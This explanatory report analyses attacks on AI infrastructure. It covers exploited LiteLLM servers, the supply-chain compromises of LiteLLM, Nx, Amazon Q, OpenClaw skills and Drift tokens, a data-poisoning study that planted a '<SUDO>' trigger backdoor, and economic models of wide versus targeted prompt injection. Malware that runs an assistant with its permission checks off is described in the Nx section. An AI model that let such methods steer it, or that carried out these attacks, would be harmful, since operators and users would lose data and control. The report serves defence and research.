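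This second flaw became public in April, and CISA (2026) listed it on 8 June, citing "evidence of active exploitation". Attacks had begun by then, but the listing does not give a start date. Wiz later described how attackers used the flaw on its decoys to install a miner, while sending back a normal-looking reply so that the connection test seemed to have worked. Wiz also says outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks combining this flaw with the one in Starlette. That link is less certain than the exploitation itself, because CISA's entry, as copied by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists ransomware use as unknown.

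Zenity Labs saw attempts to exploit LiteLLM flaws within a day of their publication. Its decoys also recorded attacks on a flaw from 2024, which suggests that some operators take years to update. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* reports two more flaws, disclosed by Check Point in October 2026, either of which could let any user with an account gain administrative access. It mentions no attacks that used them.

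### Are these attacks opportunistic?

Several of these companies describe the attacks as more deliberate than opportunistic. Clark calls the SQL injection "targeted" in the headline. Cohen and Fogel argue that the steady volume of attacks confirms "systematic targeting of exposed AI infrastructure rather than opportunistic scanning". Wiz stresses that attackers adapted their tools to the internals of each product, and even hid a miner in a folder with the name that the coding assistant Claude Code uses.

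But a tailored attack can still be opportunistic, as it was with the remoteli.io bot. An attacker who knows where LiteLLM stores its master key can use that knowledge on every LiteLLM server they find. This fits Cohen and Fogel's advice that these attackers take "the path of least resistance" and that requiring a key would stop them. The identical greetings are best described as untargeted, and the break-ins that follow as opportunistic.

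Zenity Labs spread its decoy sensors over several regions and cloud providers, partly to distinguish internet-wide scanning from targeted activity. If the same messages reach decoys in several countries and on unrelated networks, the sender is almost certainly scanning the whole internet. Messages that reach decoys on only one provider are harder to interpret, because the sender might be interested in that provider's customers or might just have started with its addresses.

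However, decoys are bound to attract mostly attackers who don't choose their victims. A decoy doesn't belong to a hospital or bank, so an attacker who wants a particular hospital's gateway will go there instead. Careful attackers may also recognise decoys, as Censys did when it noticed machines offering an implausible number of services. The honeypot studies are good evidence that opportunistic attacks on AI servers are common, but they can't show what share of all attacks is opportunistic.

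### Losses on real servers

Even a successful attack on a honeypot does its owner no harm, so evidence of losses has to come from real servers. In 2024, attackers broke into servers running Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines. Ray's maker, Anyscale, had declined to add a password check because it believed Ray should never be exposed to the internet. Help Net Security's *AI framework vulnerability is being used to compromise enterprise servers (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) reports that the security company Oligo observed hundreds of compromised clusters in three weeks, most containing hundreds to thousands of servers. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and could have taken keys to OpenAI and payment accounts, though Oligo couldn't tell what they had done with them.

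Rapid7's scan of November 2026 provides more recent but less direct evidence. According to Ransomfeed, the scan found 7,675 exposed Ollama servers, of which 4,209 (54.8%) had traces in their model names that Rapid7 interpreted as signs of unauthorised activity. Even if that interpretation is correct, the figure doesn't measure how much anyone lost, and some of the servers may have been decoys.

LiteLLM's own developers were attacked in October 2026. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the developers found an unfamiliar user account on their internal gateway, which was open to the internet. They suspect the intruder got in through a recently patched flaw but have not confirmed it. They believe the intruder then took engineers' access tokens from the gateway's logs and used them to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM.

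## How one compromised supplier or package reaches many AI systems

An intruder broke into LiteLLM's internal gateway in October 2026, and the malicious release that followed reached everyone who installed it. This was a supply-chain attack, in which someone compromises one supplier, package or service to reach the people who use it. The attacker doesn't have to find or identify the victims, because the victims fetch the malicious code themselves.

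### What attackers alter

Developers build most software from packages that other people wrote. They download Python packages from a public registry, PyPI, and JavaScript packages from another, npm. A project often accepts any recent version, so the installer picks the newest. Packages also depend on other packages, so a developer can install LiteLLM without having heard of it. Many companies rebuild their software automatically several times a day, without anyone checking what each rebuild downloads. Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package can therefore run code on thousands of machines within an hour.

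Attackers can also publish a malicious add-on for an agent, or change what a tool server does after users have connected to it. A vendor may hold access tokens for hundreds of customers' accounts, and anyone who steals the tokens can get into all of those accounts. Text that gets into a model's training data can affect everyone who later uses the model.

Resistance to prompt injection would not have kept out the attackers in the software and token cases below, because they got in without deceiving a model.

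### Two malicious releases of LiteLLM

The first malicious LiteLLM release began with a break-in at Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, a scanner that checks software for security flaws. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) explains that Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and then took several days to replace its credentials. The attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new ones. On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP compromised Trivy.

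LiteLLM's build system ran the scanner Trivy on LiteLLM's code and automatically fetched Trivy's newest version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) also blame the decisions to run the scan in the same environment as the steps that publish LiteLLM and to keep long-lived publishing credentials there, where the compromised scanner could read them. Dholakia and Jaff run LiteLLM, so this is the company's own explanation, though it faults the company's decisions.

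TeamPCP uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, while the code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, including during the installation itself. A bug made 1.82.8 start copies of itself without limit, which crashed the computer of Callum McMahon, a FutureSearch researcher who was the first to raise the alarm. FutureSearch at first suspected a runaway session of the coding assistant Claude Code and did not find the malware until 11:40. Without the bug, the release might have stayed up much longer.

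Sources disagree about how long the malware stayed on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes and FutureSearch says 46, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI is almost certainly right. FutureSearch's own log shows a fresh copy of the malware downloading from PyPI at 11:58, half an hour after another FutureSearch post says PyPI had blocked it. PyPI also says the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which was also 11:58.

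FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads and PyPI counted over 119,000, a gap probably explained mostly by PyPI's longer window. One company's build system can download the same package many times, so neither figure is a count of victims. FutureSearch also found 2,337 packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have accepted the malicious versions. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image specified an exact version of each package.

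After March, LiteLLM separated its build steps and began signing its container images. On 21 October, its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). Help Net Security reports that the attacker used one engineer's GitHub account to change the pipeline, a second to approve the release and a third to delete the records. A signature proves that a file came from the expected pipeline, so it gives little protection once an attacker controls that pipeline. The container images were malicious this time too, including the one labelled "latest", and the package stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. LiteLLM replaced its first account of the break-in two days later because parts of it were wrong, so early reports of how the attacker got in may be unreliable.

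### Malware that used AI assistants

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript software, with 4.6 million downloads a week according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). On 21 August 2025, its developers added a flawed automated workflow. BeyondMachines describes how an attacker put commands in the title of a proposed change to the project. The workflow ran them, which gave the attacker the token for publishing Nx on npm. Kurmi (2025) dates the first malicious versions to 22:32 UTC on 26 August.

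A script in these versions ran as soon as someone installed them. Like much malware, it looked for access tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked whether the developer had a command-line AI assistant, such as Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it started the assistant with the usual permission checks switched off and asked it to search the disk for sensitive files. This may have helped the attacker get past malware scanners, which can miss a request in plain English.

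The malware was already running with the developer's permissions, and it sent the assistant a request through the same command line the developer would use. In an email or web page injection, by contrast, the assistant mistakes text in someone else's document for an instruction. The rest of the script could steal keys even from a developer who had no AI tools.

The script uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Orca Security notes that this exposed the secrets to anyone, not just the original attacker. *s1ngularity* describes a second wave in which someone used leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a personal blog post, gives totals of 2,180 GitHub accounts, 7,200 repositories and 2,349 verified credentials.

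The attack on Amazon Q a month earlier also used an AI assistant as a tool, but it failed. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, reported that an attacker obtained an access token and used it to add malicious code to the public source code of Amazon Q's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, and that the malicious code was then automatically included in version 1.84.0. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) says the code's commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. BleepingComputer reported that the version came out on 17 July 2025, six days before outside researchers alerted Amazon.

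Amazon's own checks let the code through, and only the attacker's syntax error, which stopped it from running, protected the extension's users. AWS's first notice, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), described the code change as "attempted", and only the later bulletin made clear that the code had gone out to users.

### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

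Users of the personal agent OpenClaw can extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, so attackers didn't have to break into anything to reach OpenClaw's users.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the site and found 341 malicious ones (12%). Of these, 335 used the same trick. A skill with a name like "solana-wallet-tracker" came with instructions to first install another program, which was Atomic Stealer, malware that steals passwords from Apple computers. Secure Blink dates the first uploads to 27 January 2026 and the end of the audit to 1–2 February, so the campaign ran for about five days before anyone exposed it.

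In most of these cases the attacker was trying to fool the user, but an agent that sets up a skill for the user might follow the same instructions, which would be much closer to prompt injection. Unit 42 also notes that OpenClaw doesn't isolate a skill from the agent's authority. A malicious skill can therefore act through any account the agent is signed in to, without stealing the password.

Other counts are higher. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious, and VPN Central gives a total of 1,184 by 5 February, from only 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. This higher total may include later uploads or repeated versions of the same skill. None of these counts measures how many people installed a malicious skill and lost a password.

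### One vendor's access tokens

Drift, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, is an AI chat product that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, by giving Drift an access token, a stored credential that lets one program into another without a password.

Salesloft later said that an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google's analysts estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

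The intruder did not need to message the chatbot. The attack did not require a flaw in Salesforce either, because each customer had approved the access that the token gave. The breach would have worked the same way if Drift had contained no AI. AI products do make such breaches more likely in one respect, because an assistant is more useful when it can access more of a company's systems, so its maker ends up holding the tokens for them.

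The victims included Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Proofpoint, three of the security companies that have published evidence on attacks against AI systems. Their security expertise gave them little protection once a supplier had lost their tokens.

### Being exposed and being used

Each of these attacks made headlines with a large number, usually of the people or organisations it could have reached. Far less is known about how many were harmed.

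| Case | Exposed | Known to be harmed | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Over 119,000 downloads | Mercor confirmed that the attack affected it; no full count | 1 hour 19 minutes to the first report |
| Nx, August 2025 | Anyone who installed it in about five hours | 2,180 GitHub accounts | Within about five hours |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Up to 950,000 installs | None, according to AWS | Six days |
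| OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | Thousands of downloads | No count | About five days |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | More than 700 organisations | Several companies confirmed stolen records; no full count | 12 days from the first theft to cancelled tokens |

Headlines about the March LiteLLM release presented an estimate of exposure as a count of victims. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) takes its figure from the security company CloudSEK, which also counted 430,000 automated build pipelines. CloudSEK had reconstructed who was exposed and warned that others needed to verify the result. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, also states the number as fact in the headline and adds "may have" only in the summary.

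The evidence that the attackers stole a great deal is stronger. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, says it obtained 153 gigabytes of the stolen data, which it linked to 2,488 corporate domains. But a stolen key does no further harm if its owner cancels it before anyone uses it.

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Fortune also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some customers' datasets. FutureSearch ran the malware on one of its own machines but reported that none of its users were affected.

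Attackers have to sort through what they collect, because thousands of stolen files will contain many expired keys and test accounts. Assured (2026) reports that after the March release, Wiz saw the attackers check which secrets still worked and then use some of them to explore victims' cloud accounts, in some cases within 24 hours. TeamPCP could also pass this work to others. Akamai reports that a ransomware group called Vect announced a partnership with TeamPCP after the thefts. Vect could then look for victims able to pay among those TeamPCP had compromised indiscriminately.

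In October, about four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems, the attacker began testing the stolen Amazon cloud credentials and checking whether they gave access to paid AI models. In a small number of environments, the attacker then listed users, roles and access keys. Wiz links this activity to LLMjacking, so the attacker may have valued at least some of the victims only as a source of free computing.

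The Drift intruder searched the stolen Salesforce records for passwords and cloud keys that customers had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the victims, searched its own stolen records and found 104 of its access tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them. Its customer data had still leaked, but checking quickly may have prevented a second break-in.

Attackers can also use malicious packages to compromise the next supplier. TeamPCP went from Trivy to LiteLLM in five days, and on 27 March it published a malicious version of telnyx, another Python package. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as each theft produces more publishing tokens. Attackers can therefore benefit from compromising a developer who has no valuable data, if other people install that developer's packages.

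### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from public websites, so anyone who publishes on the web can try to influence what a model learns. This is called data poisoning. Attackers often try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a certain share of the training data to poison a model, as researchers had assumed. If so, large models would be very hard to poison. For *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, they trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models trained on proportionally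 more text.

The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned this pattern would produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes and trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models. They measured the attack's success by comparing how random each model's output was with and without the trigger.

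A hundred documents didn't reliably create the backdoor, but 250 did in models of all four sizes. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was about 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If success had depended on the share of training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to have the same effect on the largest model. Anyone could write 250 documents in an afternoon, but the study did not test whether an attacker could get them past a model maker's filters and into the training data.

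The result is important, but it doesn't show that an attacker can plant an arbitrary goal in a model. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after one fixed phrase. That is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor could have, and every poisoned document was an example of it. If an attacker wanted a purchasing agent to favour one supplier while otherwise behaving normally, the model would have to recognise purchasing decisions in many forms and choose a different action in each. It isn't known how many documents that would take, or whether it would work. Anthropic noted that earlier research had found more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, harder to plant than gibberish.

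The main tests also looked at models straight after this first stage of training, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The pattern may not hold for commercial models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters. A separate experiment in the full paper went a little further than gibberish. The researchers poisoned the data used to fine-tune finished models, so that a trigger made them answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. But an attacker rarely controls a company's fine-tuning data, and answering a forbidden question is still very different from pursuing a goal.

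A backdoor also does nothing until its trigger reaches the model. An attacker could put the trigger on a public web page, and every agent built on the poisoned model might produce nonsense when it read that page. That would disrupt many systems at once, but it wouldn't give the attacker anyone's files.

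## Why attackers often cast wide instead of choosing a victim

An attacker who wants money can often earn more by attacking everyone within reach than by studying one victim. Reaching another system takes almost no effort, whereas researching a victim takes hours and is worthwhile only if the victim is valuable. Researchers at Microsoft developed this argument in the early 2010s to explain spam and password theft. It also fits many of the attacks on AI systems so far, although language models are now reducing the work needed to study a victim.

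### The cost of one more target

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, sorted attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets raises the cost only a little, as with spam. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* explains that an attacker who already has the equipment pays hardly any more to send ten million phishing emails than five million. An attack is non-scalable if someone has to work on each target, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

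Herley compared untargeted and targeted attacks using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. He assumed that the campaign broke even, so it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour on each person at the minimum wage could reach 386 people, while the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

Researching a victim makes each attempt more likely to work, but not by nearly enough to make up for the extra effort. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. A targeted attacker therefore has to find victims who are worth far more than average, which is possible only if a few people hold most of the value and attackers can identify them.

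Mass attacks also push prices down. When thieves sell stolen passwords by the million, each one fetches less, while the targeted attacker still has to pay for an hour's work. All of this assumes that attackers care only about money and that nobody can automate the work on an individual victim. Such automation was a distant prospect in 2010 but no longer is.

### A model of the two kinds of attack

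A wide attack on N systems has an expected profit of N(pv − c) − C, where p is the share of systems on which it succeeds, v is the average gain per success, c is the cost of reaching one system, and C is the fixed cost of preparing the attack.

An untargeted attack can be profitable even if it fails 99.98% of the time. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker spends $2,000 preparing an injection and $1,000 delivering it to a million AI assistants, at a tenth of a cent each. If it works on 0.02% of them and earns $50 each time, the 200 victims bring in $10,000, for a profit of $7,000.

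A targeted attack pays on average if qV > K, where q is its chance of success, V is what the attacker could extract from the victim, and K is the cost of the attempt. If an attempt costs $5,000 and has a 20% chance of success, V has to be more than $25,000. For the targeted attack to match the wide attack's $7,000 profit, V has to be $60,000.

The wide attack's profit is fragile, because it depends on tiny margins multiplied by a large number.

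| Change to the wide attack | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| No change | $7,000 |
| It reaches 100,000 systems instead of a million | −$1,100 |
| It works on 0.005% of systems instead of 0.02% | −$500 |
| Reaching a system costs one cent instead of a tenth of a cent | −$2,000 |

Attackers can also compromise many systems first and choose victims later. Someone who has hijacked 200 systems can look at what each one holds before deciding where to spend more time. Suppose one belongs to a company, and $1,000 of extra work would give the attacker a 50% chance of extracting $10,000 from it. That adds $4,000 to the expected profit. The attacker doesn't have to guess from outside who is worth the effort, which is the main difficulty for someone who chooses a victim first. The ransomware group Vect was in this position when it announced its partnership with TeamPCP.

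### Why many weak targets escape

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) asked why so many careless people come to no harm. In one survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. If security is only as strong as its weakest link, far more people should have been victims.

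In one model, the return from attacking many users at once depends on the average across all of them. The expected profit is (1 − s) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N), where s is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is the gain from that user, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N users. If most people resist an attack, the expected gains may be too small to cover the cost, and the attacker gives up, which also spares the few who would have fallen for it.

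Breaking into bank accounts that use the owner's dog's name as a password can earn an attacker very little, even though it looks easy. Suppose each account holds $100, 1% of people choose such a password, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, only one person in a million is vulnerable. If 100 attackers have the same idea and share the proceeds, each makes an average of $1 for every million people attacked.

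A flaw in one company's home-made assistant may go unexploited because it is rare. The owner of an open Ollama server lacks that protection, because thousands of servers share the weakness and are easy to find.

Florêncio and Herley assume that attackers are strangers to their victims, want only money, and can't tell beforehand who is rich or careless. They also consider consumers rather than companies, which limits how far their argument applies to AI systems used by businesses. A company's size and industry are usually public, so an attacker can reasonably guess what it is worth.

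Worthwhile victims get much harder to find as they become rarer. Suppose one person in 100 is a worthwhile victim, and a person who shows certain public signs has a 90% chance of being one. If only one person in 100,000 is worthwhile, that chance falls below 1% for a person who shows the same signs. Herley argues in a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, that this makes many attacks unprofitable even though they are technically possible.

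Some attackers get their victims to identify themselves. Herley (2012) notes in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that sending the first scam email is almost free, but the correspondence that follows takes many hours. A scammer therefore loses money on everyone who replies and then backs out. An absurd story about West African millions puts these people off at the start, so most of those who reply are gullible enough to pay. In a catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. The explanation is persuasive, but it comes from a mathematical model that Herley did not test on scammers.

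Cormac Herley's model assumes that every attempt costs the attacker something and that each victim yields either a fixed net gain or nothing. Attacking everyone is then profitable only if the share of people who yield a gain is greater than cost ÷ (net gain + cost). If 1% of people do, the net gain from each has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

The blind prompt injection that Wiz described works similarly, since attackers need to spend time only on the servers that respond. Unlike a scam email, the prompt doesn't have to look absurd, because attackers can tell from the responses which servers to pursue.

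### When many products share a model

Much of this reasoning treats each user's chance of falling for an attack as independent of everyone else's. AI products are less independent, because many run on the same few models and so tend to follow or resist the same texts.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same variety. They prove that even without such a shock, a group can make worse decisions overall after everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the more accurate choice for each member alone.

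*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures whether failures coincide by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. The same ratio can be applied to prompt injection. If two products each follow 1% of injected texts, independently of each other, both will follow the same text 0.01% of the time. If they always follow the same texts, that rate is 1% and the ratio is 100.

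In one set of experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than chance would predict. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a general model that developers adapt for many tasks. Their failures coincided more when developers trained only a small classifier on top of the unchanged model than when they retrained the model itself. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work as evidence that wide use of the same foundation model makes the problem worse, a stronger claim than the mixed results justify.

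Bommasani and colleagues tested classifiers that were not under attack, so their findings are only suggestive for prompt injection. But many AI products put a system prompt and tools around an unchanged model, which is closer to the method that made failures coincide. The public competitions provide more direct evidence, since attack texts that had worked once on a model often worked on it again.

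An attacker's expected profit doesn't necessarily change when many systems share a model. Suppose a text has a 2% chance of working on any one model and, when it works, hijacks 1% of the systems that use that model. On average, it hijacks 2% × 1% = 0.02% of all systems, the same rate as in the worked example, no matter how the million systems are divided among models.

| Models behind the million systems | Average number of victims | Chance of no victims | Chance of over 5,000 victims |
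|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each system | 200 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 50 unrelated models, evenly divided | 200 | 36% | Practically zero |
| One model for all | 200 | 98% | 2% |

The expected profit is $7,000 in every row, but with one model the attacker loses $3,000 in 98% of cases and makes an average of $497,000 in the other 2%. The victims' average losses are also the same in every row, but with one model they occur together. An insurer that covered all the systems would usually pay nothing and would occasionally face about 10,000 claims at once.

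This equality holds only if the attacker sends the text without testing it. But anyone can test texts in private by downloading an open model or paying for access to a commercial one. At $100 per test, finding a text that works on a given model would cost about $5,000 on average. The text would then bring in $500,000 if all the systems used that model, but only $10,000 if a fiftieth of them did. An attacker who tests first therefore gains much more when companies share a model. Spreading systems over several models reduces that gain, but it helps less if the same text works on more than one of them.

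Herley found a similar benefit from diversity. In one example, he divided a population's vulnerable users into 20 groups, each open to a different attack. The total number of vulnerable users stayed the same, but a profit-maximising attacker would reach only one-seventeenth as many of them, because victims for any one attack had become rare and the attacker wasted more effort looking for them.

A shared model or service also helps defenders, because its maker can sometimes protect everyone with a single change, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

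### How AI changes attackers' costs

Targeted attacks cost more than wide ones because they need more human work, some of which language models can now do. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that attackers have had to choose between doing something generic to millions of people, such as encrypting their files for ransom, and doing something carefully fitted to a single bank. Attackers could combine the two by using a language model to read each victim's files and choose what to do with them.

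In a test on half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron, a conventional tool for detecting sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, with over 95% correct. It also found material that no search for a fixed pattern would catch, including evidence that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a criminal could use for blackmail.

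The conventional tool cost $1.50, while the cheapest language models cost about $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. That is far too much to spend on every target of a wide attack that earns an average of one cent per target. But reading a similar amount of mail from each of the 200 victims in the worked example would cost only $80 to $130. Using a language model to read mail is therefore most useful after a break-in, when the attacker can use it to decide which victims deserve more effort.

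Tailoring the attack itself has to be much cheaper. If individually written messages raised the success rate in the worked example 4.5-fold, from 0.02% to 0.09%, the average gain per target would rise by 3.5 cents. A person can't research and write a message for that price, but a language model might be able to. At one cent per message, the expected profit would rise from $7,000 to $32,000. However, the 4.5-fold improvement comes from the experiment on people that Herley cited in 2010, and an AI assistant may respond quite differently to personal details.

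Lower costs also expose small targets that attackers used to ignore. According to Carlini and colleagues, finding a flaw in software with 10,000 users costs less than finding one in software with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. If a language model can find simple flaws cheaply, a small company that built its own assistant can no longer rely on its size to protect it. A program that can read social media pages could also collect personal details, such as pets' names, about many people.

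Carlini and colleagues think a model's mistakes matter little to criminals, because an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value. That is reasonable for scam emails but less so inside a company's network, where one mistake may alert the security team and end the intrusion.

Their attacks were demonstrations, but three months later criminals did something similar with the malicious Nx packages, which used victims' AI assistants to look for secrets. The search was billed to the victims' accounts, so it cost the attackers nothing. The hacking agents that Zenity Labs and Markovic described in 2026 ran on hijacked models, so the attackers behind them also avoided most of the cost of running AI.

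These cases show that criminals have automated parts of an intrusion. They don't show how much money the attacks made, or whether tailoring them to each victim earned more than using a generic script. The evidence that AI-personalised phishing has changed the balance between wide and targeted attacks is even weaker, because it relies mostly on falling prices.

Collecting the money may limit attackers more than breaking in does. Herley points out that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank notices. A thief with a million bank passwords and ten mules can steal only as much as the mules can move, even if better phishing emails bring in more passwords.

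This obstacle is smaller for some attacks on AI systems. The operator of silver.inc sold discounted access to other people's models and didn't need a mule, nor does someone who mines cryptocurrency on a hijacked server. Both can make money from almost any victim, which gives them a reason to cast wide.

### Attackers who do choose

These models leave out some of the most serious attackers. Florêncio and Herley exclude anyone with a personal motive, as well as advanced persistent threats, which are long and well-resourced intrusions, often by states. A state that wants a particular ministry's correspondence can't use the inboxes of 200 strangers instead. It may also be willing to spend far more than the documents would sell for, so a targeted attack that would lose money for a criminal can make sense for an intelligence service. Carlini and colleagues also set states aside, arguing that they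 already have the resources they need and would have gained little from the AI models of early 2025.

Organised criminals choose victims too, when the value is large and easy to see. Banks are one example, and companies whose AI systems can make payments without approval may become another.

Records of known attacks probably exaggerate the share that are wide. Herley notes that an attack on millions of people is hard to miss, so defenders and rival criminals soon learn of it. An attack on one company may be known only to the attacker, or only to the attacker and the company, which may have reasons to keep quiet. If wide and targeted attacks were equally common, but outsiders learned of 90% of the wide ones and 10% of the targeted ones, the records would contain nine wide attacks for every targeted one. The real detection rates are unknown, so we can't tell from published cases how common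 targeted attacks are.

An attacker may also choose one victim carefully in order to reach many others. An attempt that costs $5,000 and has a 20% chance of success breaks even if success is worth $25,000. A software supplier that would yield little money on its own can still justify that attempt. If its software runs on 10,000 systems, each worth an average of $5 to the attacker, success is worth $50,000. LiteLLM was such a supplier. Once attackers could publish under its name, their malicious releases went to anyone who installed them.

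## How decision-making authority makes a system a more attractive target

LiteLLM was worth attacking because so many people install its software. A system that nobody else depends on can also be worth attacking if it has enough authority, meaning what it can decide or do without further human approval. More authority almost by definition gives an attacker more to gain from controlling the system. Attackers may not necessarily put more effort into such systems, though, because they may be unable to see how much authority a system has, or because the systems with the most authority may also be the hardest to take over.

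Authority is different from capability. A highly capable model that only drafts text for a person to review has very little authority, while a simple program that approves refunds on its own may have a lot.

### Data, actions and judgments

Some attackers, such as the intruder who stole Drift's access tokens, want the data a system can read. That intruder could copy customers' records without further approval because Drift already had permission to do so. EchoLeak showed that attackers could also reach a company's data through prompt injection.

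Other attackers want the system to act for them, for example by making a payment or changing code. *SoK* describes this as using an agent's privileges to do something the attacker can't do directly. The clearest case is a theft in May 2026 from a cryptocurrency wallet belonging to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

An attacker may also want a favourable decision. Systems that review adverts, screen job applications or rank search results make decisions that are worth money to the people affected, even if the systems hold no secrets and control no money. The fake advert for "military glasses" that Unit 42 described was an attempt to win such a decision. Khodayari and colleagues list hiring workflows and search pipelines among the targets of planted instructions. None of these attempts is known to have succeeded, but a success would be hard to notice because, for example, a rejected applicant has no way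 of knowing that someone else's CV contained hidden instructions.

A system can have more decision-making authority than its owner intends. Suppose a model ranks 500 applications and a recruiter reads the top 20. The recruiter makes the final choice, but the model has rejected 480 people without anyone's approval.

### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a company's assistant reads invoices and pays them without approval up to a fixed limit. An attacker would have to spend $5,000 to study the company and prepare a convincing false invoice, and the attack would have a 20% chance of success. If the limit is $5,000, the expected gain is 20% × $5,000 = $1,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If the limit is $50,000, the expected gain is $10,000, or twice the cost.

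A targeted attack breaks even when the payoff from success equals the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, here $5,000 ÷ 0.2 = $25,000. If better protection reduces the chance of success to 5%, the break-even payoff rises to $100,000.

| Payment limit | Attacker's expected profit at 20% success | Attacker's expected profit at 5% success |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | −$4,000 | −$4,750 |
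| $25,000 | $0 | −$3,750 |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | −$2,500 |
| $100,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 |

The limit has to apply to the total the assistant can pay before someone checks. If it applies only to each payment, ten false invoices for $5,000 are worth as much to the attacker as one for $50,000.

Requiring approval also reduces the assistant's authority, but it works by lowering the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an accountant reviews every payment and misses one false invoice in ten. The attacker's chance of success falls from 20% to 2%, and the break-even limit rises from $25,000 to $250,000. If the accountant approves everything without checking, the limit stays at $25,000.

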